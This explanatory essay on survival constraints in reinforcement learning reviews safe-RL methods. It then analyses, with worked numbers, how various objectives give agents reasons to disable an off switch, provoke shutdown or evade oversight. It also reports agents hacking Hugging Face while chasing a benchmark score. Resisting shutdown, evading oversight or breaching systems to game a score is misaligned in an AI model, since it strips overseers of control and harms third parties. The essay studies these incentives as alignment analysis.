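In *Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning*, Pitis (2019) asks what kind of discounting a rational agent should use. The argument starts from seven axioms, four of which are standard in expected utility theory. The other three require that the agent ignore differences between plans that could never affect what happens, that its plans stay consistent before and after each action, and that the distant future eventually stop mattering. From these axioms, Pitis derives a Bellman equation with a discount factor Γ(s, a) that can vary with the state and action.

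The axioms allow this factor to vary. In Pitis's example, an agent walks forever along one of three paths on a cliff. The high path is worth 50, the middle one 0 and the low one 100, and the agent can jump down but not climb up. Pitis also assigns values to several plans that include jumping down. These values satisfy the axioms, but no model with one state per path and a fixed γ can reproduce them. With γ = 0.9, a model that matches the values of the best plans makes the high path worth −30 and the middle path worth −20, which reverses their order.

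Pitis's Γ can also be greater than 1, as long as the agent discounts in the long run. This makes it more general than a chance of survival, which cannot exceed 1. The axioms support letting the discount factor vary, but they do not show that discounting represents death.

Pitis also proves that, for any fixed γ, a designer can choose rewards that give the best policy its correct value. For the energy-store agent, the designer would drop the death state, keep γ at 0.9 and cut the reward for hunting at energy 1 from 3 to about 0.33. The cut equals the 2.7 units that an agent loses to the danger if it always hunts afterwards.

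The new rewards can still rank other plans wrongly. Suppose the agent plans to hunt once at energy 1 and then feed steadily if it survives. The plan is worth only 10 from energy 2, so its true value at energy 1 is 3 + 0.81 × 10 = 11.1, more than the 10 from always feeding steadily. With the new rewards, its calculated value is only 0.33 + 0.9 × 10 = 9.33. An agent that had not yet found the best policy could therefore choose the worse of these two plans.

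## What learning agents do under each kind of constraint

In the earlier examples, the energy-store agent's designer knew the exact odds of every hunt. A learning agent has to estimate such odds from experience. Depending on the constraint, it estimates the set of states from which it can survive, the probability that a run contains a failure, or the average cost of a run.

### Why fatal mistakes are hard to learn from

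An agent that dies collects no more data, so each run contains at most one death, and a careful agent's records contain almost none. To be 95 per cent confident that an action's risk is below p, a designer needs about 3/p trials without a death. The 0.001 per cent limit that the air passengers from Provincetown chose would require about 300,000 safe flights.

Errors in an estimated viability kernel can make an agent too cautious or not cautious enough. If the estimate wrongly leaves out energy 2, the energy-store agent can't hunt at energy 3, because a failed hunt would take it to energy 2. It feeds steadily forever and never collects the data that would correct the mistake. If the estimate wrongly treats hunting at energy 1 as safe, each such hunt has a one in ten chance of killing the agent, so discovering the error by trial takes ten hunts on average and ends in the agent's death.

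### Learning the kernel from records

Wang and Zhang avoid this danger by learning the kernel from recorded data. They follow the trimming procedure described earlier, training a neural network for each pass. The first network learns which states have recorded actions that lead to a safe next state. Each later network learns which states have recorded actions that lead back into the set kept by the previous pass.

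Wang and Zhang drop states cautiously, because a dropped state never returns and its loss can cause the states that lead to it to be dropped too, while a state kept by mistake can still be dropped later. They keep any state from which a recorded run stayed safe for as many steps as the current pass requires. They drop any other state only if an estimated share of less than 10 per cent of the recorded behaviour from it leads back into the set.

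The learned set then provably contains only viable states, and it includes any part of the kernel where the recorded behaviour was likely enough to remain. The proof assumes small estimation errors and a world without randomness. If an energy-store agent can only hunt, and 90 per cent of its recorded hunts at energy 1 succeed, the method would keep that state even though the true kernel is empty.

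In a second check, the agent takes its intended action only if it estimates at least a 99 per cent chance of staying in the set, which would rule out hunting at energy 1. An action with a 0.5 per cent risk would still pass, and taking it 100 times carries a 39 per cent risk of death. If the intended action fails, the agent takes whichever of ten candidates has the lowest predicted cost, even if that one is also unsafe.

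Wang and Zhang tested the learned set on a simulated car that moves at constant speed and has to steer around a round obstacle. They compared it with two other methods:

| Method | Doomed states classed as safe | Viable states classed as unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Wang and Zhang's, from 200,000 recorded steps | 0.42% | 0.62% |
| FISOR, from the same records | 0% | 5.52% |
| FVI, given the car's equations of motion | 0.21% | 0.91% |

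FISOR never approved a doomed state, but it shut the car out of far more of the space it could have used.

On 17 simulated robot and driving tasks, Wang and Zhang's agents used only 3 to 4 per cent of the allowed cost on average. On the robot tasks, the competing method with the highest reward scored 0.73 against their 0.56, but exceeded the cost limit by 41 per cent on average. Wang and Zhang's stated aim was no violations, and a low average cost does not show how many runs achieved that.

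### Exploring without crossing the boundary

The agent in *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* gradually explores states that its recorded data don't cover. It learns a model of the world from a first batch of data and uses the model to train a safety filter, which replaces a dangerous action with the nearest permitted one. The filter also keeps the agent away from states where the model's predictions are unreliable. As the agent collects data near the edge of the permitted region, the model improves there and the region grows.

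In one test, the agent had to balance a pole on a cart while driving to a goal at the edge of the safe area. It failed at most once in each of ten training runs. In this test and another with a simulated two-legged walker, it had at least 100 times fewer failures than three other methods. These counts exclude any failures while the first batch of data was being collected. The walker's performance stopped improving early, probably because the permitted region grew too slowly in a space with 17 state variables.

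Allowing more risk during training can bring little benefit. *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs* (2025) reports results for a simulated train under different safety budgets. In one setting, raising the budget from 0.001 to 0.1 increased the average number of crashes in training from 0.3 to 124, while the final return rose from 9.4 to 10.2.

### Keeping more safe actions available

An agent can also learn to keep its distance from a boundary without locating it exactly. Entropy regularisation has this effect because it favours states with more safe actions. In *Viability of Future Actions*, the strength of the effect depends on the temperature, α. In a state with n safe actions, an agent that stays safe can earn an entropy reward of at most α ln n per step, which is 1.10α beside a cliff with three safe moves and 1.39α in the open with four.

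In one experiment, an agent had to hold up a pendulum and failed if the pendulum tipped past 90 degrees. The reward drew the agent towards 40 degrees, where its motor was too weak to recover. Training included no external disturbances, but the tests added random noise to the agent's actions. Agents trained at higher temperatures kept the pendulum more upright and withstood stronger noise.

A hopping robot also became more robust at higher temperatures, but it moved more slowly, and some training runs produced a robot that stood still. High temperatures can cancel out a fixed penalty for failure, so a designer has to raise the penalty along with the temperature. These agents learned in simulation, where they could fail and start again.

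### A separate penalty for each state

Many training methods enforce a constraint with a multiplier, a penalty that rises while the agent breaks the limit and falls while it complies. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning*, argue that a single multiplier makes an agent too cautious in safe places and too careless in dangerous ones. They train a network to give each state its own multiplier λ(s). If F(s) is the expected discounted number of future violations from s, the target for each update is

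max{λ(s) + ρF(s), 0}

where ρ is a positive number that controls the size of the update.

Earlier networks of this kind were unstable because the multipliers lagged behind the agent's behaviour. They stayed too low while the agent took risks, then overshot, and the network spread the error to neighbouring states. Zhang and colleagues add a penalty on the square of F(s), which takes effect immediately, and fit the network directly to the target. They prove that the method converges to the best policy within the constraint if the return is concave and the violations are convex in the policy, though neither condition is guaranteed in practice.

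Of the eight methods tested on eight simulated tasks, this one had the best overall combination of reward and cost. But Zhang and colleagues relaxed the limit on F(s) from 0 to 0.1 to avoid excessive caution. F(s) can't be negative, so with a limit of 0 the rule would never lower a multiplier. With a discount factor of γ = 0.99, which they used, a policy can satisfy the relaxed limit even if it has a 10 per cent chance of an immediate one-step violation, or is certain to commit one 230 steps later.

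The learned multipliers also show that these violations, unlike death, can end. Inside an obstacle, the multiplier was lower when the robot moved faster, because a faster robot gets out sooner.

### A limit on the probability of failure

Mestres and colleagues aim to limit the probability that a run contains any violation. After each batch of runs, their algorithm estimates how a change in the policy would affect reward and risk. It then moves the policy in the direction that improves reward, changing that direction only as much as needed to respect the limit.

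They prove that a policy that starts within the limit will, with high probability, stay close to it throughout training. How far the policy can exceed the limit depends on bias in the estimates and on the number of runs per update. For a sampling error of 0.01 and a 0.1 per cent chance of a bad estimate at each update, their formula requires at least 166,000 runs per update. The experiments did not meet the formula's requirement, so the guarantee does not cover the trained robots.

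The algorithm tended to stall when it scored each run only as safe or unsafe, possibly because this gave it too little information. Mestres and colleagues therefore limited the expected number of unsafe steps. As described earlier, this substitute is safe but can be far too strict when failures are permanent.

They also discounted later costs because this worked better in practice, although it loosens the limit on late failures. With γ = 0.99 over the 500 steps of a humanoid run, a nominal limit of 5 per cent guarantees nothing unless the designer tightens it.

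The robots still performed well. A humanoid learned to walk, squat and crawl, and a small drone learned to avoid moving obstacles. They broke their safety limits much less often than robots trained without a constraint using PPO, a standard algorithm. The policies worked on real robots without further training.

On the squatting task, Mestres and colleagues also tested several fixed penalties and two algorithms that limit expected cost. Their method was safer than both algorithms, but PPO with a well-chosen penalty did about as well. The right penalty varied greatly from task to task, and they knew of no way to choose it in advance.

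### Limits on average cost

The standard constrained Markov decision process limits the expected total cost of a run. If C is that total and d is the limit, the agent solves

max E[G] subject to E[C] ≤ d

A typical algorithm estimates E[C] from a batch of runs and raises a single multiplier when the estimate exceeds d.

A limit on expected cost does not bound the cost of any single run. With a limit of 25, a policy meets the constraint if nine runs in ten have zero cost and the tenth has a cost of 250. If costs are never negative, the limit implies that at most one run in ten can have a cost of 250 or more, by Markov's inequality.

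*Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) guarantees that, with high probability, every policy the agent tries during learning has an expected cost within the limit. This paper too notes that the probability refers to the learning process, and that a run under an approved policy can still exceed the limit. *SteinGate* (2026) applies a function to each run's total cost before averaging, so the constraint can target high-cost runs.

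Trained agents can also exceed a limit on average cost. *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested two new algorithms with a limit of 25. In a task where a simulated car has to press buttons, one had an average cost of 58.8 after 3 million steps. The other kept its cost to 4.0 but had a return of −1.6, so it had learned almost nothing useful.

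### Agents that track a remaining budget

*Saute RL* (2022) adds the remaining safety budget to the agent's state to bound the cost of every run. Each cost reduces the budget, and once the budget is used up, the reward becomes minus infinity. The ordinary Bellman equation applies to the enlarged state, so existing learning algorithms can solve the problem. Varying the starting budget during training can produce one policy that works for a range of budgets.

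This budget measures harm already done, whereas the risk budget described earlier measures the probability of failure still allowed. It suits harm that builds up, such as wear on a machine. If death is the only harm counted, the budget stays full until the agent dies, so the agent gets no warning. The method then amounts to an infinite penalty for death, which has the drawback described earlier.

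An agent can also have budget left but be unable to avoid exceeding it. *Beyond Hard Constraints* (2026) therefore uses the set of states from which an agent can stay within its remaining budget, which is a viability kernel for the enlarged state. When the limit applies to discounted cost, the method divides the remaining budget by γ at each step. With γ = 0.99, an unused budget of 10 grows to about 27 after 100 steps, so an agent that has incurred no cost early on can do more harm at once later.

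The starting budget can also change during training. *Effects of Safety State Augmentation on Safe Exploration* (2022) adjusts it automatically and reports that this can reduce violations while the agent learns.

*Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation* (Yu, Bae and Lee, 2026) addresses tasks that never end. It replaces the infinite penalty with a bounded one that grows with the running total of violations. The paper proves that, with high probability, this total grows roughly no faster than the square root of the number of steps, so the average violation per step shrinks towards zero. Safe steps can offset earlier violations in the total. The proof assumes that the agent can move between all the states that matter in the long run, so it does not cover an agent that can choose between living forever and risking death.

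### Comparisons on the same task

In *MDPO*, Zhou, Yu and colleagues (2026) compared two constraints on two tasks with a simulated robot hand. One limited the total cost of a run, and the other the highest cost at any step. When trained with only the limit on total cost, the hand stayed within that limit but had more violations at individual steps, because a brief violation adds little to the total. With only the limit on the highest cost, it had fewer violations but learned more slowly and less steadily. Using both constraints gave the best balance.

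This is direct evidence that a limit on total cost can leave dangerous moments uncorrected. But the limit on the highest cost, like the limit on total cost, applied to an average over runs, so neither hand was under a strict survival constraint.

*Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Post-Training Reachability Verification for Robot Navigation* (2026) compared unconstrained training, limits on expected cost and limits on CVaR, using the same underlying algorithm for each. VIA, a CVaR-based method, had the lowest collision rate, at 1.7 per cent. Average cost is a poor guide to how safely an agent copes with sensor errors. VIA had a higher average cost than RCPO, a method based on expected cost, but scored better when the study checked safety under those errors.

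None of these studies compares all four formulations (a strict survival constraint, a limit on the probability of death, a limit on expected cost, and CVaR) on the same task with permanent failure. Comparing results across studies is no substitute, because the tasks, training data and definitions of failure differ. A method may look safer because its algorithm is better or because its agents could recover from their mistakes. The experiments support adding limits on individual states when brief violations matter, but they do not show which formulation would keep the most agents alive for a given reward.

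## Whether artificial agents should have survival constraints of their own

Engineers usually keep a robot from failing because its owner wants it to work. Some researchers propose machines that would protect themselves for their own sake, as animals do. Critics worry that such a machine would have a reason to stop people from switching it off. The strength of that reason depends on the objective the designer chooses.

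### Vulnerable machines

Man and Damasio (2019), in *Homeostasis and soft robotics in the design of feeling machines*, argue that an intelligent agent in an unpredictable world should have its own "meta-goal of self-preservation". Like an animal, it would regulate its body's state to stay within limits compatible with survival. They suggest building such machines with soft robotics. They expect the machines to work better across a range of environments and to have something equivalent to feelings, which would give them a reason to care about what they do.

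A machine of this kind has to monitor its own internal state. According to the summary in Science News' *A will to survive might take AI to the next level*, a machine that sensed its own vulnerability should act to minimise threats to its existence. Man and Damasio see this as an advantage, but those threats may include an owner who wants to turn the machine off.

### Coupling one agent's needs to another's

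A machine that looks after only itself might be a poor companion. In *Empathic Coupling of Homeostatic States for Intrinsic Prosociality*, Yoshida and Man (2024) tested in simulation whether self-regulating agents would help each other. They based their simplest test on experiments in which capuchin monkeys shared food through a mesh.

In this test, only one of two agents, the possessor, has food. Each agent's energy is either high or low, and high energy has a 10 per cent chance of becoming low at each step. The possessor can eat, which makes its own energy high, or pass food, which does the same for its partner. A run ends if either agent has low energy for ten steps in a row. Yoshida and Man trained the possessor under four conditions, 20 times each:

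| Condition | Sees its partner's energy | Partner's drive counts towards its own | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | No | No | Rarely passes food, short runs |
| Cognitive empathy | Yes | No | Much the same |
| Affective empathy | No | Yes | Often passes food, long runs |
| Full empathy | Yes | Yes | Passes food more selectively, long runs |

In the last two conditions, the possessor tried to reduce its own drive plus half of its partner's. The results were similar when the possessor had to carry food along a corridor, and when both agents moved around a field where an agent with too little energy could not move until its partner fed it.

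*Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior* (Yoshida and Man, 2025) removed direct access to the partner's energy. Each agent instead displayed a signal that depended on its internal state, much like a facial expression. The possessor learned how its own signals matched its states, then used this to interpret its partner's. In the corridor, both agents survived for an average of about 350 steps with cognitive empathy, 2,147 with affective empathy and 2,600 to 2,800 with full empathy. Even an untrained interpreter extended the runs somewhat, which Yoshida and Man could not fully explain.

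The coupled agents' help is unsurprising, because feeding the partner reduced their own drive. Seeing a partner's need made no difference to agents whose own drive did not depend on it, which is the more informative result.

The coupling also has a limit set by the designer. In the corridor, the drive is the square of the energy deficit, and a meal restores 0.1 units. If the agent with the meal has a deficit of 0.4, eating reduces its total drive by 0.07. Passing the meal on reduces its total drive by more only if the partner's deficit exceeds 0.75, and the partner dies when its deficit reaches 1.

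These experiments did not test a survival constraint. The possessor's run ended when its partner starved, so an agent required to keep its run going would have had a selfish reason to share. But an agent that stays at its set point receives a reward of 0 per step, which is also the usual value of a run that has ended. The uncoupled possessor therefore lost no reward by letting the run end. An extra reward for each step of survival might have made it share without any empathy.

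### Having enough

Bounded needs could also make an agent less greedy. In the homeostatic theory that Yoshida and colleagues review, a full animal loses reward by eating more. If its drive is the square of its distance from the ideal level, eating 4 extra units reduces its reward by 16. The energy-store agent instead earns 3 from every hunt, no matter how much energy it already has.

However, a limit on an internal variable does not limit what the agent does to keep that variable within bounds. A machine that needs only a moderate battery charge could still try to control the power station. If it maximises its probability of survival, it may never stop seeking more energy. For an energy-store agent that can only hunt, going from energy 5 to energy 6 cuts the risk of death from 0.0017 to 0.0002 per cent, and every further unit cuts it again.

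An agent with a finite penalty for dying would stop collecting energy much sooner if collecting it reduced its reward. With γ = 0.9 and a penalty of 175, the sixth unit of energy is worth only about 0.002 units of reward. An agent with bounded needs is therefore easy to satisfy only if it also accepts some risk of not meeting them.

### The off switch under each objective

Suppose that the energy-store agent feeds steadily for ten undiscounted steps, and that its owner has a 10 per cent chance of switching it off after the fifth. The agent can pay some reward at the start to disable the switch. If being switched off counts as death, the most it would pay is:

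| Objective | Highest price for disabling the switch |
|---|---|
| Never die | Any amount |
| Maximise the probability of survival | Any amount |
| Maximise expected return with a death value of −D | 0.5 + 0.1D |
| Maximise expected return with at most a 5 per cent chance of death | Any amount, in at least half of runs |
| Maximise CVaR at level 0.1, with no death penalty | 5 |

Under a strict survival constraint, no reward can compensate for shutdown. The agent must also stay within the viability kernel, which excludes any situation where it could not prevent its owner from switching it off. If the owner has a switch that the agent can never disable or escape, the kernel is empty and the constraint cannot guide the agent's choices. An agent that maximises its probability of survival would still resist shutdown, even with only a one in a million chance of success.

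If an agent with a death value is shut down after five steps, it loses 5 units of reward and incurs the penalty D, so it accepts a shutdown order if resisting would lose it more than 5 + D. A designer who raises D to make the agent careful also raises the amount of reward it would give up to avoid shutdown. At the penalties needed to stop it hunting at energy 1, about 175 with γ = 0.9 and 15,000 with γ = 0.999, the agent would give up 185 or 16,000 units of reward there to stay on.

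A chance constraint lets the agent accept some orders. With a limit of 10 per cent, it could accept all of them in this example, but then it could take no risk when hunting. It might also change its mind when an order came. If it could still refuse and applied a fresh 10 per cent limit at that point, it would have to refuse nine orders in ten.

CVaR makes the agent give up more return in advance to avoid shutdown than an agent that maximises expected return would, even with no penalty for death. The runs that end in shutdown are the worst tenth, so the agent acts as if shutdown were certain when deciding how much to give up. As with the risk of death, this reason to avoid shutdown can disappear after good luck.

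Leaving survival out of the objective does not make an agent neutral about shutdown. Martin and colleagues point out that an agent can reason effectively about death without representing it explicitly. Whether the agent resists or seeks shutdown, as with death, depends on the sign of its rewards.

### Treating authorised shutdown as safe

A designer can respond by defining failure as damage or starvation and treating an authorised shutdown as a safe absorbing state. The agent can then obey a shutdown order without breaking its survival constraint. In the example, the agent would have given up any amount of reward to disable the switch, but now it would give up at most 0.5. That amount is not zero because the agent still loses reward when it is off.

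The change has a side effect if the agent maximises its probability of avoiding failure. An energy-store agent that can only hunt has an 11.1 per cent risk of dying when it starts at energy 1, but no risk once it is safely switched off. It would therefore try to get switched off at once, perhaps by provoking its owner. This could be useful in a machine about to break down, but not in one that is supposed to work.

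The designer must also decide which shutdowns are authorised. If a shutdown ordered by a thief counts as failure, a strict constraint forbids the agent from obeying any order with even a one in a million chance of being forged, when refusing is safe. With a penalty of 200 for failure, the same doubt adds only 0.0002 to the expected penalty for obeying. Redefining failure therefore works much better with a finite penalty than with a strict constraint, unless the agent can be certain who gave the order.

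### Time limits and indifference

A designer can also require the agent to survive only until its task ends. An agent that maximises expected return with no death penalty then loses less reward from shutdown as the task proceeds, from 5 units with five steps left to 1 unit with one step left. Under a strict constraint, the agent resists shutdown until the last step, however much reward it gives up by doing so, and then stops resisting. A time limit mainly reduces how long the owner has to wait, which is little help if the agent is doing something dangerous in the middle of its task. It also fails if the agent counts rewards from later tasks.

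Another proposal is to make the agent indifferent to shutdown by giving it whatever reward it would lose. In the ten-step example, with no death penalty, an extra reward of 5 units at shutdown makes the return 10 whether or not the order comes, so the agent has no reason to disable the switch.

The compensating reward has to match what the agent loses by shutting down. If it were 6 units, the agent would gain from every shutdown order and would have a reason to provoke one. If it were 4, the agent would still resist whenever resisting reduced its return by less than 1. The right amount also changes with the agent's state. With γ = 0.9 and no death penalty, an agent that always hunts has an expected return of 27.1 units from energy 1 and 29.7 from energy 2, so a fixed reward of 28 would make it seek shutdown at energy 1 and resist it at energy 2.

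Even with the right compensating reward, the agent has no reason to keep the shutdown switch working. If a high-reward hunt happened to damage the switch, the agent would still hunt. Indifference also doesn't help with a strict survival constraint that counts shutdown as failure, because no reward can make up for breaking the constraint.

### What developers require and how models behave

Suleyman (2026), who heads Microsoft's AI division, opposes giving AI systems drives of their own in *A warning about 'model welfare'*. He observes that language models have no homeostatic need to survive and says they must remain without innate preferences or motivations. The essay is mainly about consciousness and rights, but he also argues that a system that believed it had rights might be impossible to control.

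One of Suleyman's examples suggests that an agent can be dangerous without trying to preserve itself. In July 2026, a large group of OpenAI agents hacked the AI platform Hugging Face while trying to get the highest score on a benchmark. Coordinating agents assigned those running out of computing budget to experiments that would help the group. One agent was told to continue only if it accepted "permadeath".

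This behaviour makes sense if only the group's score matters, since one agent can stop while the others carry on. Removing a survival drive would not have fixed that objective. But the incident was not a controlled shutdown test, so it is weak evidence about how the agents respond to an order to stop.

Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (February 2026) lists loss of control among the serious risks the company assesses. This includes cases in which people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a deployed model.

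In September, Microsoft published a draft code of conduct for its own models. According to Reuters' *Microsoft drafts code of conduct to keep its AI under human control* (2026), the models must never resist correction or shutdown, and must treat any violation of the code as a failure. Woollacott (2026), in *Microsoft's new code of conduct promises more control over AI development*, adds that they must not try to evade human oversight. Microsoft was not yet using the draft in training when it was published, but planned to revise it after a public consultation and use the new version to guide model development from 2027.

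The rule "never resist shutdown" has the same form as a survival constraint, except that the failure is resistance instead of death. No reward can justify breaking it, and it does not weaken when the agent reconsiders its plan. The ban on evading oversight matters too, because without it an agent could block orders from reaching it and still obey every order it received.

If shutdown counts as death, a designer cannot combine this rule with a strict constraint on the agent's own survival, because every action breaks one of the two when the owner orders a shutdown. A vulnerable machine of the kind Man and Damasio propose could follow Microsoft's rule only if its failure set excluded authorised shutdown, or if its own survival had lower priority than the rule.

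Writing the rule down does not ensure that a trained model follows it. By the calculation in the previous section, a developer would need to run about 30,000 tests without seeing any resistance to be 95 per cent confident that the model resists fewer than one order in 10,000. The tests would also have to resemble the situations in which people will use the model.

Developers disagree about whether a model's own interests should count. Reuters contrasts Microsoft's statement that its AI is "not conscious" with Anthropic's uncertainty about whether Claude could have moral status. Suleyman criticises Anthropic for interviewing a retired model, Claude Opus 3, about its preferences. Someone who thinks a model might have interests could consider them when deciding whether to switch it off, without giving the model a reason to resist.
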